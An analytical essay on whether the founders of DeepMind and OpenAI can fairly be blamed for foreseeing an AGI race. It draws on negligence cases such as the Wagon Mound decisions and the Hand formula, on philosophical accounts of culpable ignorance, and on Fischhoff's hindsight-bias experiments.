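# Foreseeability and hindsight bias in blaming the founders of early AI labs

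## What the founders are accused of, and what the accusation must show

Two small groups of people founded the research laboratories DeepMind, in 2010, and OpenAI, in 2015, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. Both laboratories are now near the front of AI development, and critics blame their founders for starting, or at least intensifying, a race to reach AGI first. The critics usually argue that the founders "should have known". They may be right, but they know how things turned out, which the founders could not know when they acted. Their judgment can therefore easily be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened.

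### The two foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met the year before as researchers at University College London, and Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. In a profile of Legg, TIME described their mission as developing AGI and then using it to solve humanity's problems. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel and his firm were DeepMind's first major backers, investing £1.4 million, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). Google bought the company in 2014, its largest European acquisition according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*.

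Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement, OpenAI (2015), lists Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The other founding members were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Donors, including Thiel, committed $1 billion. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, noted that Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, so at least one of OpenAI's founders already knew something about the older lab.

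In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded a competitor, Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the current boom, in November 2022. In 2023 Google merged its Google Brain group with DeepMind, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 Amodei, Altman, Brockman and Hassabis spoke within hours of each other in favor of limits on AI or a global pact to keep it under human control.

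### Who makes the charge

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) writes in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that people who worried about AI in the early 2010s hoped to leave DeepMind, the first big AI company, alone, let it go slowly and avoid hype. In his view, OpenAI's founding ended that plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn about powerful AI, is harsher. Big Think quoted him as saying that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

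In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, makes a broader accusation against the founders of both labs, the people who funded them, and Yudkowsky himself. The accusation against Yudkowsky has some basis. He introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, and Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next.

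Alexander objects to founding a second lab when one already existed, while Torres thinks people who feared AGI should have had nothing to do with building it. A good defence of DeepMind's founders might therefore fully satisfy Alexander without persuading Torres at all.

### Five claims

Written out in full, the accusation against any one founder has five parts:

1. The decision to found the lab fed a race.
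2. The race is harmful.
3. That harm was foreseeable at the date of the decision.
4. This founder ought to have foreseen it.
5. Someone who had foreseen it would have acted otherwise.

If any one of these fails, the charge fails in this form, though some other charge might survive.

"Race" should mean competition in which each lab has reason to move faster or take less care because rivals might get there first, which is narrower than several labs working on the same problem. For example, when Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Sharma and Monalisa observed in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company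 in such a race can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is not.

Torres thinks there would probably be no AGI race without the people who feared AGI. That is hard to establish, because on the day OpenAI launched, Fortune (2015) named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as places where much AI research was already happening. Ordinary AI research is not the same as a race to AGI, however. The accusation also needs only the weaker claim that the founders sped up AI progress. Alexander's version is that every advance brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His evidence is a shift on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) moved from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year. That cuts the time for alignment research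 from twenty years to eight. He admits that the shift looks like an overreaction. It also followed a burst of progress seven years after OpenAI's founding, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the founding.

People also disagree about whether the race is harmful. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Legg was much more hopeful in 2023, when he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would work out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its makers intend. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI. If LeCun is right, a rival to Google might even have been good. Altman made a similar point when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying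 that the founders did not want AGI to be under any one person's control.

Someone could grant that the founders fed a race and that the race is harmful, and still think the founders blameless. The dispute over hindsight starts here. Later knowledge only helps in judging what the founding caused and how bad the result is, which nobody could have known in 2015. But whether the harm was foreseeable, whether a given founder ought to have foreseen it, and what that founder would then have done are questions about a person at a particular time, given the evidence available then. These two standpoints are usually called ex post, judged after the outcome is known, and ex ante, judged from what was known before it.

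These three questions are easy to confuse. A harm can be foreseeable to somebody without every founder being at fault for missing it. Legg had written a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" before he helped to start DeepMind, whereas Brockman came to OpenAI from Stripe, a payments company. Perhaps both had a duty to think equally hard about where AGI research would lead, but an accuser would have to argue for that.

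A founder might also have foreseen a race and gone ahead anyway. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Torres describes similar reasoning among people who fear AGI, who think that someone will build it eventually, so it might as well be them. A founder who reasoned this way knew the risks, or thought he did, so the complaint against him should be about what he concluded from them rather than that he should have known.

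### Foreseen, foreseeable, likely, certain

Suppose a woman comes home late and leaves her bicycle across the shared stairs of her building. If she realises that a neighbour could trip over it, she has foreseen the accident. If she doesn't, the accident is still foreseeable, because a reasonable person in her place would have seen a real risk. The accident is not certain or even likely, because on most nights nobody uses the stairs after midnight, and most people who do will notice a bicycle.

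Now suppose one of her neighbours falls and breaks a wrist. She was careless ex ante, whether or not anyone fell, because she took a small but avoidable risk of injuring other people. The injury does not change the odds she faced that evening, although ex post it is tempting to say that a fall was bound to happen.

People on both sides of the argument about the founders use these words interchangeably. "Nobody could have been sure that this would happen" is true but does not help the founders much, since the accusation only requires that a race was a real risk. A critic who has shown that a race was foreseeable has not shown that the founders expected one, or that it was the most likely result. The legal and moral tests of foresight deal with how large a risk has to be before a person ought to notice it, and how hard that person has to look.

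Legg foresaw AGI but was unsure when it would arrive. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. The same year he called it his "number 1 risk for this century". Torres quotes that line, along with Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both quotations are damaging if the charge is that the founders ignored the danger of AGI. But both men were talking about what such a system might do, not forecasting how many companies would be trying to build it or how little time those companies would feel they had.

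### What "it" refers to

The accusation "they should have seen it coming" does not specify what "it" was. The race of 2026 depends on at least three developments, and a founder could have predicted any one of them without predicting the others.

The first is scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by increasing computing power, data and model size. The second is commercial pressure, which means that a lab's need for investors and revenue begins to determine how fast it works and what it releases. The last is competition, which means that other capable labs pursue the same goal and stay close enough that delay would hurt a lab's position.

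They reinforce each other. If progress comes mostly from scale, it is expensive. Writing in 2023, Alexander used $100 million as an example of what a lab might spend on computers for training, and $1 billion as the next step up. Few donors will give that much, so the lab turns to companies and investors, who want products. By mid-2024 OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft, according to Salon. A successful product then shows every rival that it can be done.

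But none of the three follows logically from the others. In 2010 someone might have expected plenty of rivals and also expected AGI to come from a clever algorithm that a small team could run cheaply. Labs could race under those conditions without much need for investors. Someone else might have predicted scaling but assumed that governments would pay for it, as they pay for particle accelerators. A founder may have been right about one of these developments and badly wrong about another, which a yes-or-no answer to whether they foresaw "the race" would hide.

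OpenAI's launch announcement touches on all three. Brockman and Sutskever expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years, a modest claim that leaves open what AGI would eventually cost. They wrote that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus on a good outcome for people. They also promised to collaborate freely with other institutions and to share any patents with the world. They wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). That last ambition makes it harder to defend the founders on competition, because people who plan to give their results away should expect others to use them. None of this settles what they privately believed, because a launch announcement is partly advertising and some of the founders wrote about Google in rather different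 terms in their emails to each other.

### Why 2010 and 2015 need separate verdicts

In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis said AI was "a very unfashionable area" in 2010. He has an interest in remembering it that way, since it makes the company's rise more impressive, but other testimony supports him. Legg told TIME that many people found talk of AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, thought Legg's forecast was crazy until 2023. A race is hard to foresee when almost nobody else wants to take part. But the founders did not share the general scepticism, and because they expected the field to succeed, they had some reason to expect others to join it once it did.

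By December 2015 the evidence was different. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, had begun to beat older methods at image recognition, speech recognition and translation, as Brockman and Sutskever themselves wrote. Large companies were doing much of the research. Google had bought DeepMind within four years of its founding, so OpenAI's founders had an example, which DeepMind's founders had lacked, of a large company acquiring an independent AGI lab. Competitors already existed, and the founders had to judge how they would respond to a new lab with famous backers and a billion dollars in pledges.

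So one can consistently excuse Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for founding DeepMind in 2010 and blame Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman for founding OpenAI in 2015, which is roughly Alexander's view. Blaming the first group and excusing the second is harder to defend on grounds of foresight, at least foresight about competition.

Later decisions should also be judged by the evidence available when they were made. Part of Alexander's complaint is that after Musk left, the people who remained at OpenAI did nearly everything they could to challenge others to a race. That may be fair, but by then they had evidence that nobody had in 2015. OpenAI also wrote its charter later, and in it said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The charter is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had foreseen a race by the time they wrote it, but a claim about December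 2015 needs evidence from 2015 or earlier.

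## What counts as reasonable foresight

Negligence law is a useful place to look for a test of the founders, because courts have been deciding for well over a century what careless people should have foreseen. Using the test doesn't imply that the founders broke any law. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and judges find it only where the harm was of a reasonably foreseeable kind. Moral philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses, and their dispute matters most for people who never thought about a risk at all.

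### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In October 1951 the engineers of the ship Wagon Mound carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding a ship. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, concluded that it was safe and let it resume. Two days later molten metal fell on cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The waste set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

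In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually known as *The Wagon Mound No. 1*, a wharf's owner sued the company that had chartered a ship after furnace oil from the ship caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. But the oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways, and under an older English rule, a careless person who had caused some foreseeable damage had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. Viscount Simonds wrote that even a fool is wise after the event, and that "it is the foresight of the reasonable man which alone can determine responsibility". The company did not have to pay for the fire, because fire was a different kind of harm from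 fouled slipways.

The exact course of events matters much less than the kind of harm. In 1958 some Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The expert witnesses agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even if the way these burns happened was not. Lord Reid added that a defendant is liable even if the injury is much worse than anyone would have expected, so long as it is of the same kind.

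An accuser has to show more than that the founders could have predicted something would go wrong with AI, but doesn't have to show that they could have predicted ChatGPT, Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment or the departure of the people who started Anthropic. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends a lot on how the accuser describes it.

Legg and Altman had both said that AGI might be extremely dangerous. If the complaint is that the founders made a catastrophe with AGI more likely, a race is just one way it could happen. The reasoning in *Hughes* then counts against them, since they foresaw the harm and at most missed its route. If the complaint is about the race itself, and the pressure it puts on labs to hurry and take less care, the danger they foresaw is more like the fouled slipways, a foreseeable harm that doesn't show a different one was foreseeable too.

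### Small risks and cheap precautions

A harm can be foreseeable and still so unlikely that a reasonable person would ignore it. In August 1947 a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club, in Manchester, hit a ball nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood about 17 feet above the pitch. It struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. The club knew this could happen, because balls had reached the road before, though only about six times in 28 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Porter pointed out that if a mere possibility of injury were enough for negligence, nobody could drive a car. Lord Radcliffe thought it would be fair for the club to compensate Miss Stone, but said negligence is about fault. Similarly, someone might think the founders owe the public something without thinking they were careless.

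Fifteen years later Lord Reid, who had also sat in *Bolton v Stone*, explained the limits of that decision in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), another lawsuit over the Sydney fire, brought by the owners of two damaged ships. The trial judge had found that the Wagon Mound's officers, had they thought about it, would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and he concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council reversed him on that point. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person neglects a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing, the oil was worth money, and discharging it into the harbour was an offence.

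The same fire was therefore legally unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966. The plaintiffs' tactics partly explain the difference. In the earlier case, the manager of the wharf had let the welding resume, so if his employer had argued that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the defendants could have replied that the manager should have foreseen it too. At the time, that reply would have defeated the whole claim. Some of the founders' accusers have a similar problem. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, so if he thinks they should have seen a race coming in 2010, he needs to explain why he didn't, or why he made the introduction anyway.

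*The Wagon Mound No. 2* implies that "a race looked unlikely" isn't a complete defence for the founders. They also need to say how hard it would have been to do something about the risk, which varies enormously with the precaution. They could easily have spent a few weeks asking economists, historians of arms races and people at rival labs how others might react, and written down in advance what the new lab would do if a race began. Not founding the lab would have been a very large sacrifice, at least from the founders' point of view.

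### The Hand formula

The best-known way to weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 the barge, the Anna C, broke loose from a pier, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left the evening before. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called for help from two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard.

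Hand wrote that the answer depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the loss if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Judge Learned Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held that, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, the barge owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

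Suppose that on any given night there is a 1 in 500 chance that a neighbour will trip over the bicycle on the stairs and break a wrist, and that a broken wrist is as bad as losing £5,000. Then P × L is £10. Carrying the bicycle down to the basement takes two minutes, which we can price at £1, so its owner ought to do it. If the neighbour risked only a £100 bruise, P × L would be 20p and the owner could reasonably leave the bicycle where it was.

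Suppose the possible loss is $10 trillion, the scale of a severe global crisis rather than human extinction. If founding a lab adds one chance in a million of such a loss, P × L is $10 million. A founder would then have to take any effective precaution that cost less than that, even though most people ignore one-in-a-million risks every day. Dividing the burden by the loss gives the probability at which the duty begins. If the burden is giving up the lab, valued at the $1 billion that OpenAI's donors pledged, the duty begins at one chance in 10,000.

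The threshold is far lower for extinction. Seven billion lives at $1 million each come to $7 quadrillion, so a founder would have to give up a $1 billion lab if founding it added more than one chance in seven million of killing everybody. Given how Altman wrote about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, it's hard to believe he put the danger anywhere near that low, although the threshold applies only to the danger OpenAI would add.

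This looks like a quick proof that the founders were negligent, but it isn't one.

One problem is that P and L are guesses. The cricket club could count the balls that had reached the road, but nobody in 2010 or 2015 had a record of past AGI races. An honest person could have put the added risk at one in a hundred or one in a hundred million, and the verdict depends on which estimate is used. Someone who knows that a race followed will probably find the higher number more plausible, and experiments on negligence judgments test for this sort of effect.

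B also includes the good that the precaution would prevent, so it is larger than it looks. The founders thought that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer. If a lab had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing $10 trillion in benefits that would otherwise never arrive, giving up that chance would add an expected $1 billion to B. Some of OpenAI's founders also regarded the lab itself as a precaution against one person or company controlling AGI. If they were right, staying out also carried a small probability of an enormous loss, and the same multiplication could be used to argue that not founding the lab was unreasonable.

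The precaution might also not work, so its value depends on how much it reduces the probability of the loss. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion loss was 1% with OpenAI and 0.99% without it, because Google, Facebook and others would have carried on regardless. Staying out would then reduce the expected loss, P × L, from $100 billion to $99 billion, so a $1 billion sacrifice would only break even. Comparing the sacrifice with the full $100 billion would wrongly make it look like an obvious duty. If staying out would have made no difference, the founders had no duty under the formula to do it, however terrible the race. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand actually used differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name, and the usual modern version does compare the cost of extra care with the harm it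 would prevent.

Courts also apply a filter that the bare formula lacks. In *The Wagon Mound No. 2*, Lord Reid set aside risks so far-fetched that no reasonable person would pay them any attention, and he weighed the burden of avoiding a risk only once it had passed that test. Some such filter seems necessary, because a large enough L would otherwise imply a duty not to make an ordinary decision. But the filter relies on common sense about what is far-fetched, and in 2010 the common view among AI researchers was that AGI itself was far-fetched. DeepMind's founders can't very well appeal to that view, since they had started a company on the opposite assumption.

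The Hand formula makes a much stronger case for investigating race risks than for not founding a lab. Suppose a serious investigation costs $100,000 and has a one in a hundred chance of leading the founders to do something that averts the danger. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the investigation is worth paying for once the danger's probability exceeds one in a million. Investigating also gives up almost none of AGI's benefits and doesn't commit anyone to leaving the field to Google. So a founder can reasonably reject the argument that the formula forbade him to start a lab and still have no good explanation for never looking into what would happen next.

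### Experts, custom and boardrooms

This assumes we know what a reasonable founder would have known. In *The Wagon Mound No. 2*, the standard was what a properly qualified and alert chief engineer would have known. Someone who takes on a specialised job has to know what it requires, including things an ordinary passer-by might not know, such as that furnace oil can burn on water.

American courts apply an especially demanding version of this to manufacturers. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in which an industrial worker had developed asbestosis and mesothelioma after 33 years around insulation. According to ELR's digest of the decision, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the makers of the insulation had failed to test their products or use scientific knowledge about asbestos that had been public for over 30 years.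 The case is best known for the rule that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its own products, which includes keeping up with the research. The court imposed strict liability for a dangerous product, which doesn't depend on proving carelessness, but its account of what a manufacturer ought to know is useful outside that setting.

If we apply the expert standard to the founders, it matters what they were supposed to be experts in. Legg and Sutskever were experts in machine learning. A race between labs is mostly a matter of economics and politics, and being good at training neural networks doesn't make anyone good at predicting how Google will respond to a competitor. One reply is that people who set out to build AGI for the benefit of humanity have taken on a job that includes thinking about rivals, and if they lack the expertise they should hire it. That seems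 right to me, or at least hard to reject given the founders' stated aims. But the asbestos companies were ignoring decades of medical research on real workers, whereas the work on AGI races was mostly essays and theoretical arguments. An expert who had read all of it might still have been unsure.

Founders might also say that hardly anyone else in the field was worrying about a race. Hand dealt with that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American coast sailed into a gale, and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day that would have warned the tugs, but they had no working radio receivers. Only one tug company supplied receivers, and the others relied on whatever sets their crews owned. Hand held the two tugs liable. He wrote that even a general custom of doing without radios would not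 have excused them, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Common practice in a trade is good evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

That removes a complete defence but doesn't prove the charge. Radios were cheap and reliable, and everyone knew what they were for. Hand also had unusually good evidence of what a careful captain would have done, because the captains of four other tows had heard a milder forecast earlier that day and taken shelter. They decided before the storm, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Equivalent evidence for OpenAI would be that people with similar ambitions decided before December 2015 not to start an AGI lab because they feared a race.

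Hand went further and said that when some in a trade think a device necessary, they are right and the others are too slack. That rule works for radios but would be a bad one for forecasting, because somebody in any field is always worried, and the most anxious person would set the standard for everyone else.

Company law is much more forgiving. Under the American business judgment rule, courts leave a director's decision alone if the director made it in good faith, with reasonable care, and in the reasonable belief that it served the company. Schwarcz's *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking* gives two reasons for the rule: good people would refuse to serve as directors if they could lose everything over an honest mistake, and judges have little business experience to draw on when second-guessing them.

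Under this rule, courts review how the directors made a decision, not how it turned out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which said that even a decision a judge later considers "stupid" or "egregious" is no ground for liability if the directors used a rational process or acted in good faith. When Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over losses in the financial crisis, the court again refused to hold them liable. According to Akin Gump's *Risk Management*, the court said that even expert directors are not personally liable for a "failure to predict the future".

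A founder who had consulted widely, taken the possibility of a race seriously and concluded that an open nonprofit would calm things down would do well by this standard, even if he was wrong. A founder who never considered the matter is in a weaker position, because he can't claim credit for a careful process. Cydney Posner, of the law firm Cooley, explains that the protection assumes that directors considered all the material information reasonably available, and that courts treat a bad decision differently from an "unconsidered failure" to act. Directors are hard to sue even for such a failure, because shareholders have to show a lack of good faith.

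The analogy also has a serious weakness. The rule mostly applies when shareholders sue on a company's behalf, and shareholders chose to invest, can spread their money across companies and keep the profits when a gamble succeeds. The public never agreed to any gamble with AGI. Schwarcz himself thinks that managers whose decisions could seriously harm society should include the public when they calculate expected value. The rule's bar on inferring a bad decision from a bad result seems worth keeping, but not its leniency about how much risk people may take with other people's lives.

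### When ignorance is itself a fault

A founder in late 2015 might never have asked how other labs would respond to a new one, simply because the question didn't occur to him. A court applying ordinary negligence law would have little trouble finding him at fault if a reasonable person in his position would have asked. Moral philosophers find his case much more puzzling, because he did nothing that he thought was wrong.

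Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know about the danger, but he would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission by which someone fails to improve what he knows or makes it worse. The doctor then causes the harm unwittingly, and if he is to blame for it, the blame has to come from the earlier failure.

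The founder's benighting act would be failing to ask anyone about rivals in the autumn of 2015. To blame him on this basis, an accuser has to show that he ought to have asked, that the answers would have revealed a real risk, and that he went ahead because he didn't have them. Accusers tend to skip the second step. If well-informed people at the time would have told him that sharing research openly would reduce competition, asking them would have changed nothing, so his failure to ask did no harm, though it may still have been lazy. Smith also thought that extending blame from a benighting act to its consequences required an argument. Suppose two founders were equally incurious, but one's lab went bankrupt within a year and the other's set off a race. The second founder did more damage, but it isn't obvious that he is a worse person than the first.

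A more radical argument would excuse most such founders entirely. Michael Zimmerman (1997), in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance*, and Gideon Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, each defend a version of it. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from some earlier failure, such as not asking, for which he is also to blame. If he didn't know at the time that this failure was wrong, the same reasoning applies to it, and we have to look further back. The regress can stop only at something he did knowing it was wrong. If he never did such a thing, he isn't to blame for the act or for the ignorance that led to it.

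On this view, a founder is to blame only if he thought "I really ought to look into this" and then didn't, in which case his blame traces back to that moment. Rosen concludes that we almost never know enough about what went on in another person's head to be confident in blaming them. That would undermine almost all criticism of the founders for what they failed to foresee, unless there were evidence, such as an email, in which one of them admitted to putting the question off.

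Each step of the regress argument is hard to fault, but it implies that a scrupulous founder who worried about a race and then neglected to investigate is to blame, while a complacent founder who never worried isn't. The same reasoning would excuse the engineer of the Wagon Mound if he didn't notice that he was being careless. Most people would take these results as a sign that one of the premises is false.

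William FitzPatrick (2008) argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that blame need not trace back to a knowing wrong. He thinks ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected, given his abilities and opportunities, to take steps that would have corrected or avoided it, but didn't because of weakness of will or vices such as overconfidence, arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. He was writing mainly about ignorance of moral truths, but the account also applies to ignorance of facts. The founder in the example had plenty of opportunity to ask about the risks, since he had many contacts and several of them worked on AI risk. FitzPatrick would blame him for overconfidence if he didn't ask because he assumed good intentions would be enough, but would excuse him if he didn't ask because nobody in his position would have known whom to ask.

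Rosen and Zimmerman could reply that nobody chooses to be overconfident, and that a person can hardly be expected to correct a vice he doesn't know he has. That reply has some force for a man brought up to be arrogant in a society where everyone is, but less for an adult who is about to announce a billion-dollar project on behalf of humanity, since other people have every reason to ask him to check his own judgment.

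George Sher (2009), in *Who Knew?*, goes further than FitzPatrick. In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets into a long argument there and forgets the dog. She never decides to neglect it, and there may be no earlier moment when she should have done something to remind herself. Sher thinks she is responsible anyway. In his view, someone can be responsible for an unwitting wrong if he had evidence that the act was wrong, his failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to him, and the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make him the person he is.

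Sher's account suits the case of a founder who never looked, because it requires only that the evidence was in front of him, and nobody has to find the moment when he should have started looking. Some of the evidence was there in December 2015, including Google's purchase of DeepMind. If he missed what this implied because he was single-minded and optimistic, the failure was his own. The evidence was much thinner in 2010, so Sher's account gives less reason to hold DeepMind's founders responsible. Critics usually object that Sher explains why a lapse belongs to someone without showing that it's fair to blame him for it. Optimism and single-mindedness also make people good at founding companies.

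FitzPatrick's account seems the most useful of these for judging the founders, because records from the time can help settle what a person could reasonably have done to find out, with the contacts and money he had. Rosen's would require evidence about private thoughts that we will mostly never have, and Sher's makes it a little too easy to turn any oversight into a character flaw.

### Four levels of knowledge

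"They should have known" might refer to any of four levels of knowledge, and the standards above differ mainly in which level they use.

| Level of knowledge | Standards that use it | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| What the founder believed | Rosen and Zimmerman; the good-faith part of the business judgment rule | He expected a race, or knew that he ought to look into it and didn't |
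| What reasonable inquiry would have shown | Ordinary negligence; FitzPatrick; Smith, if skipping the inquiry was itself blameworthy; the duty of directors to inform themselves | An affordable effort would have revealed a real risk |
| What most experts believed | A defence based on industry custom, which courts treat as evidence and not as proof | Most researchers at the time expected competition of this kind |
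| What the best-informed people believed | The expert standard for manufacturers, at its most demanding | The people who knew most already saw a real risk, and the founder's role obliged him to know what they knew |

Sher's account falls between what the founder believed and what he would have learned by inquiring, because it is based on evidence the founder already had but failed to put together.

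The best default for judging the founders is what lawyers call constructive knowledge, which means treating people as if they knew what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. A standard based only on their actual beliefs rewards them for not thinking. Rane similarly argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that what anyone can foresee about harmful behaviour by AI systems depends largely on how carefully the makers have looked, and that the makers have little incentive to look. The founders of a lab are in much the same position when it comes to foreseeing a race, since they know their own plans before anyone else does.

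Majority expert opinion is a poor standard for judging DeepMind's founders, whether to blame or to excuse them. A survey of AI researchers in 2010 would probably have found very little concern about a race to build AGI. This lack of concern would excuse someone who had relied on the field's opinion, but DeepMind's founders had rejected that opinion.

The beliefs of the best-informed people are more useful as an upper limit on what founders should have foreseen. In the California Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the defendants pleaded the state-of-the-art defence, claiming that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger when they sold their asbestos products. If even the best-informed people in 2010 or 2015 could not have known that a race between AI labs was coming, no founder ought to have foreseen one. If a few people did foresee it,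 whether a founder should have done so too depends on whether the founder could have found those people and had good reason to believe them at the time. It is easy to decide afterwards that the people who turned out to be right were the best informed.

A founder's own knowledge can also raise the standard that applies to him. In *The Wagon Mound No. 1*, the Privy Council held people responsible for what they foresaw as well as what they could reasonably have foreseen, so someone who knows more than an ordinary inquiry would reveal is judged by that extra knowledge. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI. Anything he learned there about how an AGI lab behaves once a large company wants to buy it counts in judging him, even if Brockman could not have learned it through an ordinary inquiry.

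## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of blame

An accuser who judges the founders by any of these standards has to work out what someone could have known in 2010 or 2015, ignoring everything that has happened since. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s. People are bad at it on average, even when they try to be fair, but the error is often smaller than commonly believed.

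### The Gurkha experiment

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one, students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

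One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 read the same passage with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. Fischhoff gave each group a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. (The British won.)

| Ending | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
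| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who had read an ending, whichever one it was, rated it as more likely than did students who had read none. Fischhoff found the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, the estimate was higher among people who thought they knew the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of them said the outcome had been certain. A critic can therefore have hindsight bias while sincerely denying that the AI race was inevitable.

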